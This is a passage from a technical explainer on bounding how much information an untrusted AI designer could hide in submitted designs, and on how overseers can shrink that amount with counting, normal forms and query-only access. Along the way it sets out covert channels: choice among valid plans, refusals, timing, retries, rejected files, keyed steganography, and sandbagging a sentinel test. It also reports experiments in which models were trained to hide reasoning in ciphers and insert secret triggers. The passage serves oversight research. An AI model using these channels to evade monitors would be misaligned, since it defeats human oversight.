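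For larger blocks, the size of the design file may set a tighter limit than the number of untested rows. A circuit description that has to fit into 10,000 bits can specify at most $2^{10{,}000}$ behaviours, however many rows remain untested.

A receiver could recover the message by reading the circuit diagram or by applying the untested inputs and recording the outputs. The untested rows could also do damage without a receiver. If the block controls a valve, one wrong output on an untested row could open it at the wrong moment.

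### The matching lower limit

The designer can reach the upper limit of $\log_2 M$ bits if the receiver can tell the $M$ accepted designs apart. The designer and the receiver number these designs in advance, and the designer submits the one whose number matches its secret. If there are $M$ equally likely secrets, their entropy is $\log_2 M$ bits. The receiver looks up the design's number and learns the secret, so all $\log_2 M$ bits have passed.

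Occasional mistakes reduce this only slightly. If the receiver misidentifies the secret with probability $e$, a standard result called Fano's inequality guarantees at least

$$\log_2 M - h(e) - e\log_2(M-1)$$

bits, where $h$ is the same coin entropy as in the KL bound. With 1,024 accepted designs and an error rate of one in a hundred, at least 9.8 of the 10 bits get through.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) states this lower limit for messages between language-model agents. In its scheme, a message reaches the shared record only if a verifier program accepts it under fixed rules. The rules can prescribe the order of fields and the names of tools, which removes freedom in how a message is written. But if several plans would do the job, colluding agents can still signal through their choice of plan. Under Tailor's theorem, at least about $\log_2 M$ bits of information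 pass when $M$ valid alternatives remain and the agents can use them to encode equally likely states with negligible error.

The preprint has a single author and gives no proof of this theorem, although it proves an upper limit. The theorem's inequality sign is also worth checking against the original before citing it. The information cannot be strictly greater than $\log_2 M$, because $M$ equally likely states contain only $\log_2 M$ bits. The argument from a numbered list supports a value equal to $\log_2 M$, or slightly below it if the receiver makes mistakes.

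Tailor's experiments fit the idea that more choice allows more leakage. They used small open models and measured how much more often a trained decoder identified the hidden state than always guessing the most common state would. The advantage was about 35 percentage points for planning and negotiation tasks, but only about 2 points for summarisation. Tailor links the larger advantage to tasks with more valid choices. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence for the formula, which rests on the mathematics.

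A real designer may not reach the limit, because numbering the accepted set requires a *shared codebook*, knowledge common to sender and receiver that lets a short signal stand for a large amount of content. Numbering is easy when the choices are independent, as with the fifty dimensions, because each dimension can carry its own part of the message. When the tests link the choices in complicated ways, the two parties can agree on a function that turns any design into a 20-bit number. The designer then generates accepted designs until one gives the number it wants to send, which takes about a million attempts on average and twice as many for each further bit. A designer with limited computing time might therefore send only a small part of what the count allows, but overseers could rely on this only if they knew how limited its computing time was.

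### Counting a set too large to list

Nobody can list $20^{50}$ brackets, but overseers can still find an upper limit easily by ignoring some of the tests, because removing a test never makes the accepted set smaller. The 216 bits for the fifty dimensions came from the tolerances alone. If the dimensions must also pass a complicated load test, 216 bits is still a valid upper limit, though the true figure may be much lower.

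Random sampling can lower the limit a little. If a million random draws from the $20^{50}$ candidates all fail the load test, then by the $3/N$ rule the share that would pass is below three in a million. This lowers the limit by about 18 bits, to 198. Lowering it by 100 bits this way would take more than $10^{30}$ draws.

*Model counting* can go much further. Engineers write the tests as a logical formula whose variables are yes-or-no facts about the design. Five variables are enough to represent a dimension with 20 possible values. Each setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is called a *model* and describes an accepted design. A model counter is a program that counts the models without listing them all.

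Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, explain that researchers expect counting solutions to be much harder than finding one, and that counting stays hard even for some kinds of formula where finding one is easy. Still, the best exact counter in the main track of the 2023 competition solved 82 of 100 problems. The solved problems had a median of about $10^{16}$ solutions, far too many to list. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, describe a program that solved 1,121 of 1,600 past competition problems within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier method. "Probabilistic exact" means that the program aims for the exact number but accepts a small chance of error.

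Fichte and Hecher also describe *projected* counting, which separates how a design is represented from how it behaves. The user names the variables that matter, and the counter treats solutions that differ only in the other variables as one. Suppose a bracket needs a rib on the left, the right or both, and a hole on the left, the right or both. Nine combinations are acceptable. If a receiver can see only the left rib and the right hole, the projected count is four, and the limit falls from about 3.2 bits to 2.

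Overseers need only the logarithm of the count, so a rough count will do. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the limit by one bit. Approximate counters take a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and return an estimate $c$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\frac{M}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)M\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the leading program, ApproxMC, does this. The program picks a random subset of the variables and adds a condition to the formula, for example that an odd number of these variables must be "yes". About half the solutions meet such a condition. The program keeps adding conditions until only a few solutions remain, counts them, and doubles the count once for each condition. If 34 conditions leave 64 solutions, the estimate is $64 \times 2^{34}$,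 or $2^{40}$. The program repeats this with new random conditions and takes the median of the estimates.

Tan and colleagues used the default settings, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, which put the estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. Since $\log_2 1.8$ is about 0.85, overseers would add 0.85 bits to the base-2 logarithm of the estimate to get a cautious upper limit.

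A one-in-five chance of failure is too high for a safety limit, but overseers can reduce it with fairly little extra computation, because the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. A formula in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) implies that going from one in five to one in a million takes about five and a half times as many repetitions. Greater precision requires more computation than this. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the number of solutions the program may have to find in each repetition from about 72 to about 1,300, and improves the limit by only 0.7 bits. Overseers would do better to use the time to lower the failure probability.

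The guarantee does not ensure that the program will finish. ApproxMC repeatedly calls a solver, a program that finds solutions to formulas. The number of calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables that matter, but a single call can take a very long time. With 5,000 seconds per problem, ApproxMC counted 1,211 of 1,896 test problems, and Tan and colleagues report that newer methods raise this to 1,787. These problems came from areas such as circuits, logistics and program synthesis, so the success rate for machine parts could be quite different.

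A bug in the counter could also produce a count that is too low and give overseers false confidence. Tan and colleagues built a version of the counter that produces a certificate with each answer, and a separate checker that they mathematically proved correct. The checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 certificates and ran out of time or memory on the rest. The team also found a bug in the underlying solver, a slight bias in the random bits, and an infinite loop, none of which users had reported. The certificates still depend on trusted random bits, which should not come from the designer.

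Mechanical designs raise a further difficulty because stresses and loads vary continuously. Shaw and Meel's program, pact, handles formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables, and counts the settings of the discrete ones. For the bracket, overseers could express the dimensions in steps of 0.01 mm and treat the stresses as continuous variables that must satisfy the load test. The program gives the same kind of guarantee as ApproxMC, but it finished only 456 of 3,119 test problems, though the best earlier tool finished 83.

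If the tests are all linear inequalities, such as limits on sums of dimensions, specialised tools can count the solutions directly. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) describes how researchers used such a tool to measure information leaks in programs. A detailed simulation of metal fatigue is much harder to turn into a formula, so overseers may have to leave it out of the count and accept a higher bound.

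### Refusals, timing and failed attempts

The accepted set contains only designs, but a receiver may also learn from other things the designer does, the simplest of which is submitting nothing. If eight brackets would pass, a designer that may also refuse has nine options, and the limit rises from 3 bits to 3.17. The difference is largest when only one design would pass, because the choice between submitting it and refusing raises the limit from 0 bits to 1.

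*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), a single-author preprint from a consulting company, counts a denial as one possible result of a request. An AI agent can request certain permitted actions, and a gate denies every other request. With $D$ permitted actions there are $D+1$ possible results, so each request carries at most $\log_2(D+1)$ bits. Ten permitted actions allow about 3.5 bits per request, or about 27.7 bits over eight requests. The paper's three verification methods leave one gap, which is the language model's freedom to refuse to act. A separate check at the end of each session is supposed to catch this, but a detected refusal still carries information if a receiver can see that no design arrived.

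Delivery time can carry more information. A designer that may deliver its bracket in any minute of an eight-hour day has 480 options, or 8.9 bits. If the receiver sees the delivery time to the second, this rises to 14.8 bits. Overseers can remove most of this by holding every design until a fixed hour, though people who need the bracket sooner will have to wait.

The number of attempts is harder to control. Hélouët and Roumy describe a central office that collects data from several field stations and must not send them any information. A monitor lets through only two replies, "received" and "lost". The office cannot claim to have received a message that was lost, because auditors would find the gap in its records. But it can signal to a station by claiming that a message was lost when it arrived, and the station will send it again. If one message in ten really is lost, the standard capacity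 formula for this kind of one-sided error gives about 0.76 bits per message.

A designer is in a similar position with an acceptance test. It cannot make a weak bracket pass a sound test, but it can easily make a bracket that fails. If it may try up to eight times, it can choose the attempt on which it succeeds and so send up to 3 bits to a receiver who knows how many attempts it made. If it can also freely choose the minute of delivery, it can send nearly 12 bits, even when only one design would pass.

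Tailor lists such channels separately. The preprint's upper limit is the information in the message's permitted content plus an allowance for each channel that the verifier does not fully close, including timing, tool use and actions in the surrounding environment. If the overseers forget a channel or set its allowance too low, the calculated total can be below the true one.

Rejected designs need particular care because the limit on the accepted set does not apply to them. A rejected two-megabyte file could contain 16 million bits of the designer's choosing. If the test laboratory archives rejected files where other people or AI systems can read them, the designer can send a far longer message in one of those files than it could through an accepted design.

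## Hidden information in real designs and the limits of inspection

People have hidden information in working chips, computer programs, three-dimensional models and the genome of a living cell, and several of them measured how much this degraded the result. Most wanted to prove ownership with a *watermark*, an identifying mark built into the work itself so that anyone who copies the work also copies the mark. A chip company that watermarks its layouts faces much the same problem as an untrusted designer, because it has to pick an unusual layout from the accepted set without making the chip noticeably worse.

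### Ownership marks in chips

Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001), in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, illustrate the idea with a logic puzzle that has 556 solutions. The owner turns her signature into extra conditions, adds them to the puzzle and solves the result. A signature of 113 characters adds 38 conditions, and only two of the 556 solutions meet them all. Both also solve the original puzzle, so the mark does no harm. Someone who picked a solution at random would meet the conditions one time in 278. (The paper gives this chance as 0.00496, but 2/556 is 0.0036.)

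Restricting the choice to these two solutions takes about 8.1 selection bits. The signature is much longer, but nobody could read it off the solution, because a choice among 556 solutions can carry at most 9.1 message bits. The owner has to produce the signature herself and show that the solution fits it. A watermark can therefore be good evidence that somebody used a particular text, even if it can't transmit that text.

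Real chips leave much more room for hidden information. A chip layout arranges thousands of small standard circuits, called cells, in rows and connects them with wires. Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, in *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design*, marked four industrial layouts by requiring chosen cells to sit in odd-numbered or even-numbered rows. They moved cells in a finished layout until the requirements held, then ran a commercial tool that cleared up any overlaps but moved some of the marked cells back into the wrong rows. Another commercial tool then added the wires.

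With 56 marked cells, between 50 and 55 ended up in the right rows, and the total length of wire grew by less than 0.7%. An unmarked layout would match the signature that well less than once in a billion times. The team also tried much larger marks, with 1,792 cells:

| Layout | Cells in the layout | Marked cells in the right row | Extra wire | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,011 | 1,526 | 3.8% | 710 bits |
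| 2 | 12,133 | 1,678 | 3.0% | 1,180 bits |
| 3 | 12,857 | 1,740 | 3.8% | 1,450 bits |
| 4 | 20,577 | 1,597 | 2.3% | 900 bits |

The capacities are calculated from the other figures. An owner uses the marked cells to check a signature she already knows, but a designer could use each one to send a 0 or a 1. In the first layout, 266 of the 1,792 cells missed their rows, an error rate of about 15%. If the errors are independent, each cell carries about 0.39 bits. A designer who controlled the final layout could avoid these errors and use more cells, so the true capacity is probably much higher.

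The marked chips remained usable. The number of vertical connections between wiring layers rose by 2% to 4% with the largest marks. On a fifth layout, where speed was critical, Kahng and colleagues found that marks of up to 896 cells did not slow the chip. An overseer might notice a few per cent of extra wire if she had an unmarked version for comparison, but she would normally have only the layout the designer submitted. Newer methods degrade layouts even less. *ICMarks* (2024) reports no loss of quality on standard test layouts, where the best earlier method added up to 1.4% to the wire length.

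Some design choices can carry information without affecting a chip's performance. A field-programmable gate array is a chip that the buyer configures by loading a file, and some bits in the file control outputs that the design never uses. Kahng and colleagues count 12 such bits for every completely unused logic block in one family of chips. Changing these bits doesn't affect the chip's function, speed, area or power consumption, but anyone who knows where to look can read them from the file.

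Overseers want marks to be easy to remove, unlike owners. Kahng and colleagues tested removal by swapping randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring cells. In the third layout, making swaps equal to 10% of the number of cells increased the wire needed by 27%, but the 56-cell mark was still clearly recognisable. The test assumed a thief who could make only small changes, whereas overseers with their own placement tool could routinely redo the whole placement, which the team accepted would erase the mark. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes another group's mark that an attacker can remove by rerunning a single step of the chip design process, without making the chip any worse.

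### Programs, three-dimensional models and a genome

Processors often have several instructions that do the same thing. For example, adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50. In *Hydan*, El-Khalil and Keromytis used such choices to hide messages in compiled programs. Their software replaces instructions only with others of the same length, so the program stays the same size. Some replacements have different side effects, so the software leaves an instruction unchanged if a later step might depend on the difference. The modified program therefore does the same job as the original, and comparing their outputs would show no difference.

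The method fits about one bit into every 110 bits of code. A 210-kilobyte program with 158 kilobytes of code can carry 11,766 bits, or nearly 1,500 characters at 8 bits each. El-Khalil and Keromytis also proposed hiding information in the order of a program's functions, but had not yet implemented this. They counted 315 functions in an average program. These can be arranged in 315! ways, so their order alone could carry about 2,165 bits.

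Order can hide even more information in three-dimensional models. A computer usually stores a shape as a mesh of flat faces that meet at corners called vertices, and the file can list the faces and vertices in any order. Bogomjakov, Gotsman and Isenburg (2008), in *Distortion-Free Steganography for Polygonal Meshes*, put messages into this order without changing the shape, so any test of the bracket's shape would give the same result before and after. Their method carries one bit per listed item less than the theoretical maximum, or about 7,530 of a possible 8,530 bits for 1,000 vertices. A closed mesh of triangles with that many vertices has roughly 2,000 faces, whose order can carry about 17,000 more bits.

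To read the message, the receiver needs to know which order counts as unshuffled. Bogomjakov and colleagues have both sides work out a reference order from how the vertices connect, so the receiver doesn't need the original file.

In *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome*, Gibson and colleagues (2010) describe how they made a genome of just over a million DNA letters and transplanted it into a bacterium. The genome contained four watermarks, which included contributors' names, quotations and a web address. The team put two in regions where experiments had shown that the cell could survive changes, and two in regions where they predicted it could. The watermarks total 4,658 letters. Each letter has four possible values and carries at most two bits, so the watermarks can hold at most about 9,300 bits.

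The acceptance test was whether the cell would live. The cells grew and divided, and had the properties the team expected. But the test was much stricter in other parts of the genome, where a single missing letter in an essential gene had held up the project for weeks. A design can therefore be extremely sensitive to errors in one place and still leave the designer free to choose thousands of bits elsewhere.

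### Finding a message and limiting its size

Inspectors can easily detect Hydan's messages. El-Khalil and Keromytis examined 592 programs from the OpenBSD operating system and found that compilers, which translate source code into instructions, used some instructions far more often than equivalent ones. For example, any of five interchangeable instructions can test a 32-bit value, but these programs contained only one of the five, so a program that contained the other four would stand out.

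A sender who wants to avoid notice has to use each instruction about as often as compilers do. For OpenBSD, El-Khalil and Keromytis estimate that this cuts the rate by a factor of 5,099, to one bit for every 66 kilobytes of code. A program with 158 kilobytes of code could then carry about two bits instead of 11,766. Programs for Windows XP are more varied, and the same amount of code could carry about 127 bits.

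The threat of inspection can therefore greatly reduce what a cautious designer sends, but the reduction depends on what the inspector knows and on whether the designer fears discovery. An overseer who searches a program and finds nothing may still have missed a message. If she knows that only eight corner radii would pass, however, she can be sure that the corner carries at most 3 bits, even if she does not know what a message would look like.

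Christian Cachin gave a precise definition of hiding in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998). A *cover* is an object that an innocent sender might produce. Let $Q$ be the distribution of covers, and let $\bar P$ be the distribution of objects from a sender who hides messages, averaged over all messages and keys. Cachin calls the scheme $\varepsilon$-secure if

$$D(Q\,\|\,\bar P) \le \varepsilon,$$

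and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. This is the same KL divergence that measures selection bits, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Cachin assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key and that the inspector only looks at the objects and does not alter them. The inspector may know $Q$ exactly and have unlimited computing power.

The definition limits how well any inspection can work. Every inspection sorts objects into two bins, alarm and no alarm. Let $a$ be the probability of an alarm for an innocent object and $d$ the probability of an alarm for one from a sender who hides messages. Merging objects into bins cannot increase the divergence, so

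$$a\log_2\frac{a}{d} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-d} \le \varepsilon.$$

An inspector who never raises a false alarm has $a = 0$, and the inequality becomes $d \le 1 - 2^{-\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 bits, she detects at most 0.7% of the objects with messages. If she accepts false alarms on 5% of innocent objects, she can detect at most about 8% of those with messages, which is hardly better than the 5% she would detect by raising alarms at random.

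Cachin's $\varepsilon$ does not limit the length of the hidden message. If innocent designers use the four alloys equally often, the designer that uses a customer's encrypted secrets to pick alloys has an $\varepsilon$ of zero, yet each of its brackets carries two bits.

If hiding is perfectly secure, $\bar P$ and $Q$ are identical, so the designs have the same entropy as the covers and the message cannot carry more bits than that. In the OpenBSD programs, compilers tested one-byte values with one instruction 93% of the time and another 7% of the time, and never used three other equivalent instructions. The entropy of this choice is 0.37 bits, so a perfectly hidden message could carry at most 0.37 bits per test. A sender who did not care about detection could use all five instructions and send 2.32 bits per test. The compilers always tested 32-bit values with the same instruction, so a perfectly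 hidden message could carry nothing there.

These entropies depend on what the inspector knows. An inspector with only the compiled program might see a choice between two instructions as partly random. If she also has the source code and the exact compiler, she can recompile the program, and innocent compilation normally gives only one result. An inspector of AI-designed brackets has no such compiler, although she could use a public sampling procedure to define $Q$.

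### Hiding from any efficient inspector

Matching a distribution perfectly may be difficult, but a sender does not need to if inspectors have limited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines a scheme as secure if no efficient inspector can distinguish its output from innocent covers with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the secret key.

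They proved that such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result also requires that the sender and receiver share a secret key, and that the sender can draw innocent covers at random, taking account of what it has already sent.

In the basic construction, the key determines a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible design. No one without the key can distinguish these assignments from coin tosses. To send a 1, the designer draws innocent designs until the function assigns a 1 to one of them, which takes about two draws on average. The receiver recovers the bit by applying the function to the submitted design. An inspector sees a design that an innocent designer could well have submitted, and without the key she cannot efficiently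 find any pattern in which designs get submitted.

This works only if the covers have enough entropy. If innocent designers chose the same corner radius every time and left nothing else open, every draw would give the same design and the same bit. The relevant measure is *min-entropy*, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability of the most likely cover. A radius that innocent designers choose 99% of the time gives a min-entropy of only 0.0145 bits. One bit of min-entropy would take 69 independent brackets of this kind, so the designer would have to spread its message over many brackets.

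If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general-purpose inspection that catches every hidden message. It does not weaken the counting limit, because a secret key does not add designs to the accepted set.

Current AI systems may also be unable to use such a scheme unaided. Cryptographically strong methods usually need many more successive steps of computation than a language model performs internally. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, therefore leaves open whether a model could learn such a method and whether training would encourage it to. The limit on internal computation may offer little protection against a designer that can run programs. An AI system that designs machine parts probably needs to run simulations, and the same computer could evaluate a cryptographic function.

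### Could the gate read whatever the receiver reads?

A message is useful only if someone or something outside can read it, so one might argue that overseers could give the same ability to the gate, the system that decides which designs get through. If a program that plans the machining can find a message in a bracket file, the overseers could run that program first and reject the file.

This argument works for messages that need no prior arrangement. If the designer writes a plain-English request in a comment field, the gate can read it as well as any engineer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a language model was trained to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants always failed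 and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and a penalty discouraged it from mentioning nationality.

The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decisions from the summaries with the same 88% accuracy as the trained version. A gate built from the original model would therefore have been able to decode this signal without a special key. But neither version could extract anything useful from the summaries when the researchers asked about nationality, even though nationality had determined the tone. A gate may miss information because its overseers ask about the wrong thing or because it can't interpret what it reads.

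A secret key defeats the argument more completely. The host in Simmons's story could decrypt every message, but he did not have the sender's second encryption key. Likewise, the gate can measure a corner radius of 3 mm as accurately as the receiver can, but without the key it cannot determine whether 3 mm stands for a password, a date or nothing. Running the receiver's software would not help the overseers unless they also had the key.

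Shared context can serve as a key. If the designer and receiver have both seen last month's orders, the designer could use a radius to refer to one of them. In their definition, Anwar and colleagues allow the receiver and the inspector to have different keys, prior knowledge or computing power. They also describe an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues on the same loan task, in which a model began with an open code based on tone and switched to a private one after much more training.

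The overseers can therefore rely on the gate only to the extent that it has everything the receiver has. This may be realistic when the receiver is a known machining program that keeps no memory between jobs. It is much harder to arrange when the receiver is an unknown outsider, or a later copy of the designer with access to company archives.

### Measuring a message by its use

Cachin's approach needs a distribution of innocent covers, which may not exist for the written reasoning of language models. Collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a message helps someone who can read it.

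They compare a receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted system of similar ability that does not know the code. Both do the same task with and without the suspicious object. Let $I_{\text{rec}}$ be the improvement in the receiver's best achievable score when it has the object, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the improvement in the sentinel's. The *steganographic gap* is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

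Dividing by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if the object helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

For the bracket, the task might be to guess which of four customers' files the designer has read. Without the bracket, both systems would be right 25% of the time. If the bracket raised the receiver's accuracy to 85% and the sentinel's to 31%, the improvements would be 60 and 6 percentage points. The gap would be 54 points, and the normalised gap would be 0.9. The overseers would not need to know which feature of the bracket carried the message.

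The models available to Anwar and colleagues had little ability to hide information on their own, so the team created the codes artificially. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips while using code words such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. For a model with four code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had no training in code words, 0.29 when it knew two of the four, and about zero when it was the same model as the receiver.

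In a more realistic experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a secret trigger into each program. The sentinels then tried to recover the trigger from the reasoning. The trained model's advantage over them grew as its training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000. That advantage was smaller over sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than over those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that the newer models' stricter safeguards may have held them back, or that related models may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes. If the second explanation is right, a more capable sentinel will not always be better at reading the code.

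The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. Anwar and colleagues used a simple letter substitution to disguise the words in some reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when it was to detect remarks about being under evaluation, because that depended on the words. An overseer who used only the first task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

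A gap near zero is weak evidence that a design is safe. A receiver might deliberately do badly on the test to close the gap, although it would have to judge how well the sentinel was doing. It might also wait until the test is over to act on the message. A positive gap does not prove that anyone hid information, since the sentinel might be less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is harder to explain by lack of ability.

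The test is also harder to run on untrusted designs, because the overseers need the receiver or something that can decode the same messages. They may have a copy of the designer and suspect it of writing to itself, as in most of these experiments, but they are unlikely to have an outsider's secret key. The count of accepted designs covers every possible receiver and task but treats all bits alike, whereas the steganographic gap gives more weight to useful bits. Anwar and colleagues note that a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if an important decision depends on it, while a long but useless message produces almost none.

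AISI asks for theoretical limits on what a system can hide in natural language, including when overseers use defences such as paraphrasing or monitoring. The paraphrasing results so far are experimental. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning so that a sentinel could use it, which nearly eliminated the gap, but this does not establish what would happen with a code new to that model. Hidden information may be easier to bound in designs than in prose, because engineers can sometimes write a design's acceptance criteria as a formula and count the solutions, while nobody has an equivalent formula for acceptable English.

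The agenda also includes the question of how researchers could turn a weak sign of hidden information into strong evidence. False alarms make this difficult. If one bracket in a thousand carries a message, and a test detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of innocent brackets, fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. If a second test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of a message rises to about a quarter, and a third alarm raises it to about 85%. The tests must make their errors independently, so running the same test three times on the same file would not work. Even independent tests of the design would not help against a scheme that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, because each test would raise an alarm equally often with and without a message.

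## Removing choices with unique answers and standard forms

A designer with no choices to make cannot send a hidden message through its design, even one that inspectors would miss. Dalrymple has proposed a sequence of steps for removing as much choice as the problem allows, as part of a research programme on guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Ideally, the overseers ask for a design that is provably the only one to meet the specification. If several designs differ only in representation, the overseers convert the one they receive to a *normal form*, the agreed representative of its group of equivalent designs. If they cannot compute a normal form, they keep the design hidden and answer only questions that have the same answer for every equivalent design. If the valid designs behave differently, they limit the logarithm of the number of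 behaviours.

### Asking for the only answer

A proof of uniqueness shows that a bracket passes the tests and that no other bracket does. Overseers who have written the tests as a formula can check uniqueness with a solver. They add the condition that at least one variable must differ from the submitted design, and if the solver proves that no solution remains, the design is unique. With only one acceptable design, the designer can pass $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits through its choice of design, though it may still be able to signal by refusing or by its timing.

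Cryptographers have proved a similar result for encryption programs. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers a spy agency that replaces a user's encryption program with its own version. Many encryption methods start each message with a random number, perhaps 128 bits long, and nobody can tell from the output whether the number was random. The agency's program can replace this number with an encrypted copy of the user's secret key, and the message will still decrypt normally.

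Bellare and colleagues prove that the agency gains nothing if only one ciphertext (the encrypted text) decrypts correctly at each step, because its program must then produce exactly what the honest program would have. Encryption methods with this property use a stored record of earlier messages, such as a counter, instead of a random number.

The guarantee assumes that every ciphertext decrypts correctly. A program that could send an occasional faulty ciphertext would have a choice again, like a designer that can submit a bracket that fails. The guarantee also excludes timing, so the program could still leak the key by varying when it sends its output. Colombo and Vizár (2025) prove that no encryption scheme on its own can withstand a replaced program combined with a second route for stealing keys.

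### Converting designs to a normal form

Few engineering problems have a single answer, but many have answers that differ only in how they are written. Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, give sorting as the simplest way to remove such differences. To check whether two lists contain the same numbers, one can sort both and compare the results. In general, a normal form is a function $f$ that maps each design $x$ to an equivalent design $f(x)$, and maps any two equivalent designs to the same one.

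Sorting the bracket's 20 surfaces produces the same file for all $20!$ possible orderings, so it removes the 61 bits that their order could carry. The program has to sort by a property of the surfaces themselves, such as their positions. If it sorted by names the designer chose, the designer could still control the order, so the overseers should delete names and comments first. Identical entries in a parts list will tie, but swapping them leaves the file unchanged.

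The overseers can also use the methods that help a receiver. For example, they could rewrite every three-dimensional model in the reference order that Bogomjakov and colleagues' receiver uses, which would erase any message hidden in the order of its vertices and faces.

For a logic block with ten inputs, the overseers can list the output for each of the 1,024 input combinations and build a standard circuit from the list. The same standard circuit then replaces every circuit with that behaviour. But each extra input doubles the list, and a block with 60 inputs would need more than a billion billion rows. Fortnow and Grochow note that deciding whether two logical formulas always agree belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Some other kinds of equivalence are undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case.

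Experiments with language-model agents suggest that standard forms need not make the output less useful. Tailor compared ordinary messages with messages in a fixed format. With ordinary messages, a trained decoder identified the hidden state 31.5 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common state would. Paraphrasing reduced this advantage only to 24.1 points, while the fixed format reduced it to zero. The fixed format also had a higher average usefulness score, at 0.90 compared with 0.71. A better decoder might still have recovered some information about the hidden state. Tailor also reports that attackers who can no longer use formatting soon turn to the choice between valid plans.

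### Why a fixed conversion cannot add message bits

Overseers might worry that a clever designer could exploit the conversion itself. The *data-processing inequality* rules this out for message bits. Write $S$ for the designer's hidden state, $X$ for the design it submits and $Y = f(X)$ for the converted design. Then

$$I(S;X) = I(S;X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X\mid Y) \ge I(S;Y).$$

The first step holds because anyone who has $X$ can compute $Y$, so receiving both reveals no more than receiving $X$. The second step splits the information into the part that $Y$ reveals and the part that $X$ adds for someone who already has $Y$. The second part cannot be negative, so the converted design carries no more message bits than the original.

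The overseers can rely on this without knowing anything about the designer's hidden state or code. Metere uses the inequality to justify the limit on what an AI agent can leak through its gated requests. The gate has so few possible outputs that exhaustive checking is also practical. With ten permitted actions and a denial, there are $11^8$, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests, and a computer can check them all.

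The inequality requires that the hidden state reach the conversion only through the submitted design. If the sorting program also read a settings file that the designer could edit, the designer could put a message there, and the sorted file might carry it.

Overseers must also convert the design before they test it, because the converted bracket is the one they will build. Tailor likewise treats any change to a message after the final check as a serious defect, unless the system checks the message again. The inequality limits what a bracket can reveal, but it does not guarantee that the converted bracket is strong enough.

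### Answering questions about a hidden design

Sometimes we can easily tell whether two designs are equivalent but struggle to choose one representative for the group. Fortnow and Grochow illustrate this with remainders. Suppose two numbers are equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder after division by 15. The numbers 2, 7, 8 and 13 are equivalent because their squares all leave a remainder of 4. This is quick to check, but choosing a normal form would mean picking one of the four.

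A program that could always do so quickly could also find the factors of 15. Someone could choose a random number, say 2, and run the program. If it returned 7, the difference between the two numbers would be 5, which is a factor of 15. If it returned 8, the difference would be 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. Only 2 and 13 would be useless, so at least half of all attempts would succeed. The same method would work for much larger numbers, which nobody knows how to factor quickly on an ordinary computer.

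The remainder is an *invariant*, a quantity that is the same for all equivalent objects. Overseers who cannot compute a normal form can still release invariants. In Dalrymple's version, the design stays inside a sealed system, and users with a question about it have to prove that the answer would be the same for all equivalent designs.

For a logic block, users could submit an input and receive the output, since any two circuits with the same behaviour would return the same value. They could not ask how many components the circuit contains or which one comes first in the file. The system should also reply after a fixed delay, because equivalent circuits can run at different speeds.

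With query-only access, people see only a design's answers, so the designer can influence them through the choice of behaviour but not through how that behaviour is represented. If there are $B$ possible behaviours, the answers can carry up to $\log_2 B$ bits in total, however many questions people ask. Limiting the number of questions can lower this bound, since ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits.

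This arrangement suits software that repeatedly decides what to do next, such as a program that controls a valve. It is less useful for the bracket. Even if a milling machine requested one cut at a time, the workshop would have the whole shape by the last cut. The order of the cuts could also carry a message, unless the machine followed a standard cutting procedure.

### Rounding the bracket and counting what remains

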